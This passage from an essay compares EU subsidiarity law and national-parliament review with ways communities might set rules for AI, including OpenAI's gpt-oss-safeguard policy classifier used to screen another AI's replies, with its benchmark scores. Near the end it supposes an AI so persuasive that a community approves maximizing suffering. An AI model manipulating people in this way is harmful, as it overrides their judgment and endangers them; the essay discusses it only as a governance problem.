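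This argument has merit for software that companies sell across borders. A Portuguese hospital may buy a diagnostic system from a Finnish developer that Portuguese authorities cannot easily inspect, and a small developer could hardly afford twenty-seven separate approvals. The patchwork was still largely a forecast in 2021, but waiting until every country had its own rules would have made common rules harder to introduce.

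The argument is much weaker for local uses. Suppose the village council itself writes the software for its burial ground and sells it to nobody. Under the Act, people must know when they are dealing with an AI system unless it is obvious, so the council would have to tell families who send in questions. The rule is sensible, but a village could adopt it without help from the EU, and no trade depends on it. The Commission justified the Act as a whole and did not have to justify applying this duty to a village council separately.

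The AI Act leaves some choices to member states. They may keep or introduce rules that protect workers better, and they decide whether their police may use live facial recognition, within limits that the Act sets. The Commission gave reasons for common rules on products that cross borders, but for purely local uses, recital 176 asserts that common rules are needed without explaining why.

### What the Court of Justice checks

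The Court of Justice can annul an EU law that breaches subsidiarity. The United Kingdom raised the principle in a challenge to the Working Time Directive of 1993, which capped the average working week at 48 hours and guaranteed eleven hours' rest a day and four weeks' paid leave. The UK complained that nobody had shown why the Community would achieve the directive's aims better than the member states, whose rules on working hours varied widely. It made this point as part of its other arguments, not as a separate ground.

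The Court of Justice (1996) rejected this part of the case in a few lines. The Council, in which ministers of the member states vote on laws, had found it necessary to raise the level of protection and harmonize conditions. The judges held that once the Council had found this, achieving the objective "necessarily presupposes Community-wide action". They did not ask for evidence that the states were failing. On proportionality, they said the Council had wide discretion in social policy, so they would look only for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a manifest excess of discretion.

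The United Kingdom did win one point. The directive said that the weekly rest period should in principle include Sunday, and the judges annulled that sentence because the Council had not explained why Sunday had more to do with workers' health than any other day. They also noted the diversity of cultural, ethnic and religious factors in the member states. This was the provision closest to local custom, but conferral rather than subsidiarity protected the states, because the Council's power over health and safety gave it no legal basis for the sentence.

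Vodafone and three other mobile operators challenged a law with a stronger justification. In 2007 the Community capped the price of roaming calls, which customers make or receive abroad. The average retail charge was €1.15 a minute, more than five times the cost of providing the wholesale service, according to *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment. States were under pressure to cap retail prices themselves, but national caps would not have limited the wholesale charge that a customer's network pays to a foreign network. Because the two prices depend on each other, the Court accepted that a common approach was necessary. The Commission had also studied the alternatives exhaustively before making its proposal. The need for action above the national level is fairly easy to see here, because one country's customers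 were paying another country's companies.

Estonia's case tested whether an unusually capable state can keep a task. A 2013 directive on company accounts aimed to make accounts comparable across the EU and to spare small firms paperwork, so it restricted the extra information that states could demand from them. Estonia already had an electronic one-stop shop for company reports and argued that states could reduce this paperwork better than the EU could.

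In the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 18 June 2015* (2015), the judges replied that this might be true but would not help Estonia. If each state lightened the burden in its own way, accounts would become less comparable, so the two aims were linked and the EU could pursue both. They added that, under subsidiarity, the situation of a single state does not limit the EU's powers, even if that state is more advanced than the others. The EU test differs sharply here from the 1931 encyclical, under which a body that can do the work keeps it. If an AI followed the EU approach, a village with an excellent laboratory would lose control of its water testing because most other villages had none.

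The Court of Justice also said that subsidiarity "requires only" that the Union can carry out an action better because of the action's scale or effects, which is the comparative test alone. The judgment quotes both conditions from the treaty, but in its reasoning the Court never separately considers whether the states could do well enough. That is the sufficiency test, which gives the lower level most of its protection.

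In *Philip Morris Brands SARL and Others v Secretary of State for Health* (2016), the Court upheld in full a 2014 directive on flavoured tobacco, packaging and electronic cigarettes, which the tobacco company had challenged. The Court said its task was to check whether the legislature "was entitled to consider, on the basis of a detailed statement", that the Union could better achieve the objective. This wording suggests that lawmakers must at least show their reasoning. But the European Parliament notes that the Court judges the reasons by context as well as by the law's wording, and in the Estonian case the judges did not require a justification for each provision.

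The Court appears never to have annulled a law for breaching subsidiarity. A working paper for the European Parliament found no instance up to 2021. *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), a European Parliament resolution, counts two court cases that arose from national parliaments' objections, and the judges found no violation in either. The French National Assembly brought the first action by a national parliament in August 2024, challenging a regulation on asylum and migration on the initiative of 60 of its 577 deputies.

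Moens and Trone (2014), in *Subsidiarity as Judicial and Legislative Review Principles in the European Union*, conclude that judicial enforcement has been ineffective because the standard of review is so weak. The lack of annulments could also be because lawmakers drop or trim bad proposals before they reach a judge. As some evidence of this restraint, even Gareth Davies, a severe critic of the principle, gives it much of the credit for a move away from over-detailed EU rules from the mid-1990s. The light standard of review also shifts the burden of proof from the proposer, who bears it while a law is being drafted, to the challenger in court, where Estonia had to show that the legislature had made a manifest error.

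The judges also belong to an institution of the Union, so the higher level is in a sense ruling on its own claims. The working paper for the European Parliament proposed a separate chamber of the presidents of national constitutional courts. An AI developer could likewise ask people chosen by the communities to review its reasons for overriding a community.

### Who sets the aim

Davies (2006) argues in *Subsidiarity: The Wrong Idea, in the Wrong Place, at the Wrong Time* that stricter judges would not solve the problem, because the test takes the Union's objective as given and determines only who should carry it out. States have a right to pursue that objective themselves when they are capable of it, but the test gives no weight to other objectives they would prefer.

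Davies imagines two laws that most people would think went much too far, a single European contract code and a single high school curriculum. Different contract laws make it harder for firms to trade abroad, and different schools make it harder for families to move, so both laws would serve the internal market. The states could not get the same result separately. They could offer extra classes to children who arrive from abroad, but those children would still take half of one programme and half of another. He adds, provocatively, that subsidiarity gives no reason against making English the language of the EU.

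If the aim is uniform rules, no state can achieve it alone, because each controls only its own rules. The states therefore fail the sufficiency test and the Union passes the comparative one, whatever the subject. Davies finds this reasoning throughout the cases, in which a government says that health or safety is a national matter and the Court answers that the aim was harmonization. The Working Time judgment is the clearest example. He also finds it in the Commission's 2005 guidelines, which defined the problem and the general outcome before considering subsidiarity.

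The same thing could happen to the village. If the aim is a single market in coffins, the village's custom of burying people in shrouds is an obstacle to trade, which the village can remove only by giving up the custom. An AI developer would always have a reason to ignore local values if it wanted its model to behave identically everywhere, but almost never if it wanted each community to bury its dead as it thought right. A local default for AI therefore needs a rule about who may state the aim and a way for the village to contest it.

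One reply is that "sufficiently" could take account of what a state would lose. A state's measures might count as sufficient help for migrant children, given how much the country values its own schools. The Dutch jurist Paul Kapteyn similarly argued that the interest in deciding close to the citizen should count towards sufficiency. Davies thinks this strains the language, because in the contract case the states' measures would have to count as sufficient despite achieving next to nothing.

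The treaties also limit the aims the Union can pursue, and the Court sometimes rejects the stated aim. It did so with the Sunday clause, and in 2000 it annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising because much of the ban did nothing for the internal market. But the constraint is weak, because the permitted aims include one as broad as removing obstacles to trade.

States can also create uniform rules without a higher authority. American states have largely unified their commercial law by each passing the same model code. Article 5(3) refers to what the member states can achieve, without saying that each must act alone. Such cooperation is slow, and any state can drop out, so it would not have been much use against roaming charges. But a higher authority seeking uniformity could be asked to show why voluntary agreement would fail.

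Davies prefers to rely on proportionality, in a fuller sense than the treaty gives it. Judges usually ask whether a measure works and whether something milder would work as well. He wants them to also ask whether the aim is important enough to justify the damage the measure does. Posting two police officers on every street corner might be the only way to eliminate street crime, but it would still be excessive. He likewise wants the Court to weigh the benefit of a common contract code against the loss of national legal traditions.

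He concedes that states would make claims about culture and history that judges could not easily check. In a 1992 case about Sunday trading in Stoke-on-Trent, the Court weighed a national interest against free movement, but it soon retreated from that approach. An AI that modelled the villagers' idealized values might know better than a court how much the shroud matters to them. Someone would still have to decide how much their attachment counts against the coffin makers' trade, and subsidiarity provides no way to do that.

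### Barber's democratic reading

The Oxford constitutional lawyer N. W. Barber has a more favourable view of the European principle because he does not see it mainly as a rule about efficiency. Barber argued in 2005 that its legal effects may be slight but that it has enormous symbolic importance as a statement of the kind of Europe the treaty's drafters wanted. Barber's *The Limits of Subsidiarity* presents it as an answer to a question that democracy cannot settle by itself, which is what group of people is entitled to decide. When a region wants to secede, for instance, the result may depend on whether the region or the whole country votes, and a vote on who should vote would raise the same problem.

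He answers that the people a decision affects should be able to take part in it, through a unit in which they can really engage with one another. This brings subsidiarity close to the all-affected principle, though Follesdal separates the two. On this view, a unit can also be too large or too small. The British Empire was too large for a single parliament because people in England and India did not share enough political issues. A tiny state may be unable to run its own affairs, and may rely unfairly on its neighbours for defence or advanced medical care.

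This reading partly answers Davies. Supporters of a European contract code would have to show not just that it would make trade easier, but that Europeans form a public able to argue about contract law together. But the test in Article 5(3) is who can achieve the objectives of an action, and the Court has followed that wording. Barber gives a better reason for the principle than the judges have found in the text.

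Barber would also limit the principle to public bodies. He denies that smaller groups such as families always have the stronger moral claim, since a trivial family interest can clash with an important public one. Private groups tend to look after their own members, and he thinks the state makes this acceptable by protecting those who lose out. On his view, a village could claim the graveyard under subsidiarity, but a congregation would have to appeal to freedom of association or another principle.

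Barber thinks that a person can take an active part in perhaps three or four democratic units, and that more would lead to apathy and confusion. That limit exists because citizens have only so much time and attention. An AI could use the village as its extrapolation base for burials, the river valley for water and the congregation for prayers without anyone having to attend a meeting. Barber's limit would then not apply, but only because citizens would no longer be participating, and their participation is what makes his version of subsidiarity democratic.

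## Three EU proposals that national parliaments sent back for review

The Court of Justice hears a complaint about subsidiarity only after a law has passed, and it rarely overrides the lawmakers' judgment. National parliaments can object while the law is still a draft. Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, they have forced a formal review of three proposals: a regulation on strikes, a European prosecutor's office, and pay rules for workers whose employers send them abroad.

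### Eight weeks and 54 votes

*Protocol (No 2) on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity* (EUR-Lex, 2016), an annex to the EU treaties, sets out the procedure. The Commission must send its draft laws to the national parliaments at the same time as to the EU's own lawmakers, the European Parliament and the Council. It should attach a statement detailed enough to judge whether the draft respects subsidiarity. Unless only the Union may legislate on the subject, each national parliament then has eight weeks to send a reasoned opinion, a formal statement of why it thinks the draft breaches the principle.

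The eight weeks begin only when the Commission has sent out every language version, which can give parliaments extra time. For a proposal dated 16 July 2025, the period began on 4 September, according to the European Commission's *Transmission pursuant to Protocol (No 2) to the Treaty on European Union* (2025).

Each of the 27 member states has two votes, 54 in total, so Malta has as many as Germany. Where a parliament has two chambers, each has one vote, so the French Senate can object without the National Assembly. Sweden's single chamber casts both votes.

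If reasoned opinions add up to a third of the votes, now 18, the proposal gets a "yellow card". For proposals on police cooperation and criminal justice, a quarter, in practice 14, is enough. The Commission then has to review its proposal and give reasons for keeping, amending or withdrawing it.

An "orange card" requires a majority of national parliaments' votes, now 28, and exists only for laws that the European Parliament and the Council adopt jointly under the ordinary procedure. If the Commission wants to keep such a proposal, it must write a reasoned opinion. The European Parliament and the Council must then consider the question before they finish their first reading. The proposal falls if 55% of the Council's members (15 governments) or a majority of those voting in the European Parliament conclude that it breaches subsidiarity. Thirteen governments can already block an ordinary law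 by refusing to support it, so the orange card makes a proposal no easier to stop in the Council. Its main effect would be to force an early vote on subsidiarity alone.

The protocol leaves it to each national parliament to consult regional parliaments where appropriate, but has no such provision for local councils, so a village has no formal say. When the Polish legal scholar Tomasz Jaroszyński studied the system, only eight member states had regional parliaments that could make laws. In *National parliaments' scrutiny of the principle of subsidiarity* (2020), he found that reasoned opinions very rarely showed whether a regional body had looked at the proposal.

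### The right to strike, 2012

The first yellow card grew out of two disputes over cheap labour. A Finnish ferry company wanted to register a ship in Estonia and hire a crew at Estonian wages, and the Finnish seamen's union threatened to strike. In Sweden, unions blockaded a building site where a Latvian firm was using Latvian workers to renovate a school. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2007 that striking is a fundamental right. But it also ruled that if a strike obstructs a company's freedom to do business across borders, the union must justify it and keep it proportionate, which alarmed unions across Europe.

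In March 2012 the Commission tried to ease tensions over the right to strike with a proposal known as Monti II, after Mario Monti, a former commissioner whose report on the single market had called for clearer rules. The proposal would have given the right to strike and the economic freedoms equal standing, and left national courts to balance them case by case. It would also have required governments to warn one another about strikes that might cause serious disruption.

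Twelve chambers, each from a different country, sent reasoned opinions. They held 19 of the 54 votes, one more than they needed to force a review. Several argued that the Union had no power to legislate on strikes, because the treaties' chapter on social policy expressly excludes the subject. Others complained that the proposal merely repeated what the judges had said, or feared that it would disrupt how their own countries settled labour disputes.

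The first of these arguments is about conferral rather than subsidiarity. Whether the proposal was useful is a question of policy. Few of the objections directly addressed the question in Article 5(3), whether the member states could achieve the aim themselves. The Commission had a reasonable answer to that question, since it wanted to clarify how freedoms guaranteed by EU law limit strikes, and no country can settle that for the others.

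Goldoni (2014), in *The Early Warning System and the Monti II Regulation*, defends a political interpretation of the procedure, in which national parliaments guard the essentials of their countries' constitutions. On that view, it matters less whether the twelve chambers applied the treaty test correctly. A country's settlement between unions and employers can be as much part of its political order as its voting system, and a parliament is a natural body to defend it.

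The Commission withdrew the proposal in September 2012. According to the European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism*, it found no breach of subsidiarity but recognized that the proposal was unlikely to get the political support it needed. The proposal rested on a treaty article that requires every government to agree, which was unlikely when parliaments in twelve countries objected. The Commission could have drawn the same conclusion whatever their grounds for objecting. The only yellow card that ended in a withdrawal therefore served mainly as a measure of political opposition.

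### The European Public Prosecutor, 2013

People who defraud the EU's budget, for instance by claiming farm subsidies for land they don't own, steal from every member state. In 2013, only national prosecutors could take them to court. The EU's anti-fraud office could investigate, but national authorities decided what to do with its findings, and some were much keener to act than others. That July, the Commission proposed a European Public Prosecutor with sole charge of these crimes, who would instruct delegated prosecutors in each country.

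Fourteen chambers from eleven countries objected. They held 18 of the 56 votes, a total that included Croatia, which had just joined the Union. Because the proposal concerned criminal justice, 14 votes were enough to force a review. The ordinary one-third rule would have required 19.

These parliaments came closer to the treaty test than the objectors of 2012. Many addressed sufficiency by arguing that national prosecutors could do the work with help from the EU bodies that already supported them, and that the Commission should first try to strengthen that cooperation. Some also said that the Commission had not properly explained why national action fell short. But several of the strongest objections were to the office's design. Parliaments disliked its monopoly over these cases and its strict hierarchy, and some wanted a college with a member from each country.

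The Commission replied in November 2013 that results varied too widely from country to country and that too few cases ended in a conviction. It kept the proposal unchanged. It said that complaints about the hierarchy were not about subsidiarity, since they compared different designs for an EU body rather than the EU with its members. This is logically correct, but it meant that the parliaments' most practical suggestion counted for little in the review.

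The parliaments' objections had more influence in the Council. During the negotiations, governments gave the European Public Prosecutor's Office a college with one prosecutor from each participating country, and let national authorities keep some of the cases. They still could not all agree, so a smaller group went ahead under a procedure called enhanced cooperation and adopted the regulation in 2017. The European Parliament counts 20 member states in this original group. The Netherlands, Malta and Sweden joined later, although their parliaments had all sent reasoned opinions.

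The yellow card was only one cause of this outcome, because governments also had doubts of their own. The outcome still fits subsidiarity fairly well, since each country could decide whether and when to hand over the task. A few reluctant countries did so after seeing what the office had become. An AI developer could take the same approach with communities by letting those that want a shared standard adopt it first.

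### Posted workers, 2016

A Polish building firm that wins a contract in Belgium can send its own employees to do the work. Under a 1996 directive, it had to pay these "posted" workers at least the Belgian minimum rate, but not necessarily the allowances and bonuses that Belgian builders received. In March 2016 the Commission proposed that all of the host country's binding pay rules should apply to posted workers, along with most of its labour law after two years.

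Fourteen chambers in eleven countries objected. According to Jaroszyński, they had 22 of the 56 votes, more than the 19 they needed. This proposal was the only one of the three that could have received an orange card, which would have taken 29 votes, since the other two did not follow the ordinary procedure. Ten of the eleven countries were newer members in central and eastern Europe, where wages were lower. The exception was Denmark, which mainly wanted the text to confirm that defining pay was up to member states.

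Formally, the parliaments objected on subsidiarity grounds. They said that the existing rules were sufficient, that the EU was the wrong level for further action, that the proposal did not explicitly recognize national powers over pay, and that the Commission's justification was too short. But posting involves two countries by definition. If either Belgium or Poland alone decides what Polish firms must pay on Belgian sites, it imposes its choice on the other. This spillover is hard to deny, and the Commission relied on it when it kept the proposal in July 2016. The Commission added that each country would continue to set its own pay rules.

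The real disagreement was over who would gain. Firms from poorer countries would lose a price advantage, while builders in richer countries would face less competition. In *Substance and Subsidiarity*, Huysmans and van Gruisen (2019) studied which parliaments send reasoned opinions against the same proposals. They found that similar levels of economic development mattered more than ideology or geography, and concluded that parliaments use the procedure to fight over a law's substance as well as over subsidiarity. The posted workers yellow card fits this pattern closely.

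The law passed in 2018 and was tougher than the draft in one respect. The host country's labour rules now apply after 12 months, or 18 if the employer asks for an extension. The European Parliament judges that the third yellow card had no effect.

### What parliaments object to

Most reasoned opinions concern proposals that never come close to triggering a yellow card. Jaroszyński read all 185 opinions that national parliaments sent between November 2014 and October 2019 and recorded the grounds they gave. Most gave more than one.

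| Ground | Opinions (of 185) |
|---|---|
| Subsidiarity, more or less as the treaty defines it | 151 |
| Inadequate justification by the Commission | 79 |
| Proportionality | 63 |
| National sovereignty | 37 |
| Wrong legal basis | 35 |
| Excessive cost or paperwork | 31 |
| No EU power to act | 30 |
| Too much power for the Commission to add rules later | 17 |

Even when parliaments argued about subsidiarity, they usually applied only the sufficiency test, saying that their own country was managing well enough. They less often compared the EU's likely performance with that of its members, and hardly ever did both. A few parliaments wanted the decision made above the EU level, arguing that tax avoidance was a global problem and that agreements in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would deal with it better than an EU law. Some chambers sent a reasoned opinion without finding a clear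 breach of subsidiarity.

Lawyers disagree about whether parliaments should use the procedure so freely. In Jaroszyński's account, Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat want them to review only subsidiarity, not a proposal's content, proportionality or legal basis. Others think that a broader review would make EU law more legitimate. Jaroszyński himself thinks that scrutiny should start from Article 5(3) but that wider comments may do some good. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, held in November 2024 that Protocol No 2 gives parliaments a role in policing subsidiarity but not proportionality. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) notes that the case went to appeal.

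Parliaments have a good reason to stray from the subsidiarity test. As Davies complained, the test takes the EU's aim as given, so a parliament that cares about its labour model or tax system can say little within it and raises its real objections under the heading of subsidiarity anyway. The Commission can then answer the narrow legal point and ignore the rest. An AI developer that invited communities to object only on the ground that a larger extrapolation base was unnecessary would probably get similar answers, and would be unwise to discard the objections that fell outside that ground.

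### Fifteen years of figures

In November 2025 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on subsidiarity by 337 votes to 245, with 12 abstentions. Its tally since the Lisbon Treaty took effect is 577 reasoned opinions and subsidiarity checks, three yellow cards, no orange card and the two unsuccessful court cases.

The EU institutions count reasoned opinions in different ways, but the trend is clear on any count. The European Commission's yearly figures for 2010 to 2024 add up to 528. Parliaments sent 84 in 2013, the busiest year, and none in 2019, when a new Commission was about to take office and there were few proposals to examine. The number rose to 32 in 2022 and fell to 14 in 2024, another year of transition.

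Those 14 opinions covered eleven proposals and came from only eight of the 39 chambers. The Swedish parliament wrote six of them. The most contested proposal was a plan for common rules on how large groups of companies calculate their taxable income. It drew three opinions, which together counted as six votes, a third of the number needed for a yellow card.

National parliaments sent 18 reasoned opinions in 2025, according to IPEX, the database through which they share their work on EU proposals. Four proposals drew two each, and none drew more. One of the four was a plan to phase out Russian gas, to which the Hungarian and Slovak parliaments objected. Two parliaments have at most four votes between them, so no proposal came close to a yellow card. The most recent yellow card on the European Commission's list is still the one for the posted workers proposal. InfoEUROPA's *Subsidiariedad y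 relaciones con los Parlamentos nacionales 2025* (2026), a notice from the University of Valencia, records that the Commission published its report on 2025, COM(2026) 638, on 26 November 2026.

### Why there are so few cards

A parliament has eight weeks to notice a proposal among hundreds of documents, examine it in committee and, in many chambers, put it to a vote of the whole house. The European Parliament names shortage of time, the opacity of EU lawmaking and a lack of knowledge about how it works as causes of the limited use of yellow cards. It denies that national parliaments are uninterested.

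Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, since parliaments that cared enough met the deadline in all three cases. The Swedish parliament, whose committees check every proposal, meets it routinely. Jaroszyński counted 32 reasoned opinions from Sweden in five years and none from six other chambers.

Coordination is harder, because a parliament that objects gains little unless others do so within the same few weeks, and each has its own calendar, language and grievances. In the five years Jaroszyński studied, 78 proposals drew at least one reasoned opinion, and 44 of those drew exactly one. Parliaments used about 0.5% of their opportunities to object. He warns against reading the other 99.5% as consent, because a parliament may stay silent for many reasons. The same caution would apply if an AI developer asked ten thousand villages for objections and heard from fifty.

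Parliaments do at least follow each other's work. COSAC, the conference of parliamentary committees on EU affairs, surveyed parliaments in early 2026. In COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report*, 30 chambers say they consult other parliaments' opinions through IPEX when they check a proposal for subsidiarity. 31 use information from their own government, and only ten use outside academic or other third-party analysis. In most European countries the government depends on a majority in parliament, and its ministers can fight a proposal directly in the Council. The majority may see little point in objecting separately, and may not want to if the minister supports the proposal.

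AI may ease the shortage of time and staff. Five chambers told COSAC they already use it to analyse legislative proposals, though 26 of the 33 that answered a question about risks named accuracy or reliability as a main worry. A tool that summarized a draft in an afternoon would leave more of the eight weeks for persuading other parliaments, but it would not give a governing majority a reason to object.

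Since 2006, national parliaments have also been able to write to the Commission about any aspect of its plans, through what EU officials call the political dialogue. These letters carry no votes and need not allege a breach. IPEX recorded 377 of them in 2025, about twenty for every reasoned opinion, and describes a steep rise in letters and a sharp fall in reasoned opinions. This supports the European Parliament's view that national parliaments have not lost interest in EU law. They may have concluded that a formal objection achieves little more than a letter.

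### The Commission reviews its own proposals

When national parliaments show a yellow card, the Commission reviews its own proposal. It has already argued, in the statement attached to the draft, that EU action is necessary, and it must then decide whether that argument was wrong. It has done this three times and has never found a breach of subsidiarity.

This record doesn't prove bias. The Commission had plausible answers in all three cases, and a neutral reviewer might have agreed with each. The Commission's decision isn't final, because the European Parliament and the Council can still amend or reject the proposal. But nobody outside the Commission has to rule on the parliaments' complaint at this stage, so the parliaments can't know whether a neutral reviewer would have upheld it. An orange card would require others to judge the complaint, but no proposal has ever received one.

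The routine replies show how easily a proposer can answer an objection. The European Commission describes a 2024 dispute over a draft directive on lobbying for foreign governments. The Hungarian parliament said that existing national rules were sufficient and that almost half of the member states had no rules on the subject. The Commission replied that differences between national laws would fragment the single market. Hungary took the absence of rules as a sign that those countries saw no need for a law, but the Commission treated it as a gap that only a common law could close and based its reply on that reading.

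An AI system that reviewed its own proposal after a village objected would be in the Commission's position. The review might turn up a fact the system had overlooked, but the same model would be doing the review with the same aims.

### Does a single objection matter?

Jaroszyński thinks the attention to cards is misplaced. Protocol No 2 obliges the EU institutions to take account of every reasoned opinion, including one from a single chamber. He thinks the procedure is underrated as a way for each parliament to state its view, whether alone or with others.

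The European Commission replies even to a parliament that objects alone. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Principles of subsidiarity* (2026) explains that the full college of commissioners adopts each reply. The Commission also writes a joint response when objections to a proposal reach seven votes, well below the threshold for a card. It calls the parliaments' opinions an important source of information about how its proposals are seen in the member states and about national circumstances it may not know.

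The Commission replies to reasoned opinions, but the European Parliament is concerned that there is little evidence of the Commission significantly changing proposals because of them. In its follow-up, the Commission does not claim otherwise, and suggests that it may be more efficient for the Parliament and the Council to consider the objections than for the Commission to rewrite its text.

That is a fair description of what happened with the European Public Prosecutor, where the useful changes came in the Council. It also makes the influence of a single opinion very hard to measure. When an objection from one parliament resembles an amendment that a government later wins, the minister may have listened to the parliament or may already have wanted the amendment. Parliaments do not always find out which. Seventeen told COSAC that they follow every proposal after commenting on it, 13 follow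 only selected ones, and five do not follow up.

Jaroszyński is probably right that a reasoned opinion has some value even when it doesn't trigger a card. It puts an objection on the public record and obliges the Commission to answer it. That is a real gain for a parliament that wants to be heard, but a parliament that wants to keep a decision at the national level needs allies, usually including its own government.

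### Proposals for reform

The simplest reform is to give national parliaments more time to review proposals. COSAC recommended ten weeks in 2024, and the European Parliament wants twelve. The Commission already excludes the days between 20 December and 10 January from the deadline. An extra month would help chambers that now abandon a review because they cannot finish in time, and would give a chamber that objects early longer to recruit others.

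COSAC would also lower the threshold for all yellow cards to a quarter of the votes, or 14. That would have made no difference in 2024 or 2025, because no proposal drew more than six votes in the first year or four in the second.

A "green card" would let a group of parliaments ask the EU for something, not just object to its proposals. The European Parliament suggests that it should need fewer votes than the existing cards. It fits the Catholic duty to help lower levels better than a yellow card does, because a community could ask for the means to do a job and still make the decision itself.

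None of these changes would take the review away from the Commission. The European Parliament proposes discussing a "subsidiarity court", which could take over the review if it had the power to rule on drafts, but the Parliament leaves the details open. It also asks for a change in the burden of proof. Before proposing a law, the Commission should assess whether local, regional or national action could achieve the desired effect, and where the right level is uncertain there should be "a rebuttable presumption in favour of lower levels of government". This is almost word for word Follesdal's definition of subsidiarity. The Parliament found it necessary to ask for this even though subsidiarity has been in EU law for over thirty years.

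The European Commission replied in March 2026. It said that formal changes to the procedure would require the member states to amend the treaties, and that a bigger role for national parliaments should not make lawmaking slower or more complicated. It would prefer parliaments to take part earlier, while it is still preparing its proposals. On the presumption, it said that its impact assessments already explain why EU action is necessary, and it offered to explore with parliaments and others how to find the right balance between levels. It did not say that the lower level should take precedence when the answer is uncertain.

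## Communities that write rules for today's AI models

With some current AI models, a community can write the rules itself, rather than object to somebody else's draft as national parliaments in the EU can. It describes in ordinary prose what it allows and forbids, and a model applies the text. This doesn't require training a new model, so a group without machine-learning engineers could do it.

### A policy in plain language

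The clearest example is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that OpenAI released in October 2025 for judging text against a written policy. Older systems learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that these systems are not given the policy behind the labels. They infer the likely boundary between safe and unsafe from the examples, and anyone who wants to change that boundary has to retrain them.

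gpt-oss-safeguard reads the policy each time it runs. It takes two inputs, the policy and a piece of text, and returns a judgment with the reasoning behind it. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could write rules about posts that discuss cheating, or a review site could write rules for spotting fake reviews. To change a rule, they edit the document. In the software that Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes, the policy becomes the system message, meaning the instructions a model receives before any other text, and the reply ends with a one-word verdict.

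The models can also judge what another AI writes, so the village could use one to check the system that runs its burial ground. The council might write that the family alone decides who washes the body, and that any request to move a grave goes to the elders. gpt-oss-safeguard would read each draft reply to a family and flag the ones that broke a rule. Whoever runs the software would decide what to do with a flagged reply. gpt-oss-safeguard would not answer the families, because OpenAI advises against using it as a chatbot. The village's rules would filter the AI's replies, but the rest of the AI's behavior would still come from the company that trained it.

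### How well the models follow a policy

In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the most demanding test gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy.

| Model | Right under every policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% |
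| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss, larger version, before the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss, smaller version, before the extra training | 32.1% |

A model that scores below half can still judge each policy correctly most of the time. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only about 47% of the time. A village with a single policy would probably see fewer mistakes than the table shows.

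The models did much better on two public collections of messages, scoring about 83% and 80% on a measure that combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. But OpenAI used its own policies or a short adaptation of them for those tests, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would handle a village council's first policy.

OpenAI also reports that a conventional system trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the models are too slow and costly to check everything on a large platform. The cost would be small for a village with a few funerals a month. But only large organizations have tens of thousands of labelled examples, so they can enforce their rules better than a village can.

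Language is a bigger obstacle. On a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages, the larger model scored 85% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. The exam doesn't test how well a model applies a policy, but a model that understands Yoruba less well will probably misread Yoruba policies more often. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, but a village may speak a much rarer language. AI models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so these gaps may be smaller now.

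### "Bring Your Own Policy"

Audrey Tang worked on the release with ROOST, an organization that builds open safety tools for online services. ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, described the design as "bring your own policies and definitions of harm". Tang later connected it with subsidiarity in an online reply to a reader who feared an AI that would tend humanity like a gardener with fixed tastes and prune people into compliance. Tang answered that subsidiarity would mean "Bring Your Own Policy". Any community could develop its own code of conduct in plain language, and the AI gardener would respond at once if the community's values changed.

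The tool lets a lower level write rules without a higher one's approval. But OpenAI's announcement leaves the choice of policy to "the developer", meaning whoever builds the service. On a forum, that is usually the owner. In the village, it might be the council or a contractor the council hired. The model lets a community enforce its rules but doesn't determine who is entitled to write them, and it would apply a bullying moderator's policy just as it would one the members had voted on.

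Tang has experience with that problem too. When scam advertisements impersonating the businessman Jensen Huang were costing people in Taiwan millions of dollars, organizers texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what should be done. Thousands of people volunteered, and a lottery picked 447 who mirrored the country's population. They talked in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. Their recommendations included labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams and making platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes. A village could do this in its hall in one evening, and the result would have a much better claim to be the village's policy than anything the contractor wrote.

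Another reader raised a harder case, in which a community sets out to maximize suffering within its borders and its AI is so persuasive that every member approves. If other communities' AIs may overthrow it, argue with its members uninvited, or cut off its supplies, the violent community's AI could claim the same right against them. "Bring Your Own Policy" can't settle whether they may intervene, because it covers only the presumption in favour of the community. Subsidiarity also needs grounds on which a higher level may step in, and someone to judge whether those grounds apply.

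### A small AI for each place

Tang and Caroline Green, director of research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, call their broader proposal Civic AI. The institute's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* lists six principles: attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. They draw on the work of Joan Tronto, a theorist of the ethics of care. The article uses the *kami*, a Shinto spirit that lives in one patch of land and watches over it, as an analogy for an AI that listens and adapts.

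A *kami* of the burial ground would know about the stream, the old feud over the cemetery wall and the families who no longer speak to each other. It would take corrections from the villagers and have no role in the next village. Civic AI's sixth principle includes "enoughness", which means that a system should have enough resources for its work and not try to extract more. Tang elsewhere describes this as caps on resources, agreements not to expand, and plans for succession. Pius XI told large bodies not to absorb small ones, and Civic AI also limits the small ones by barring their AI systems from growing.

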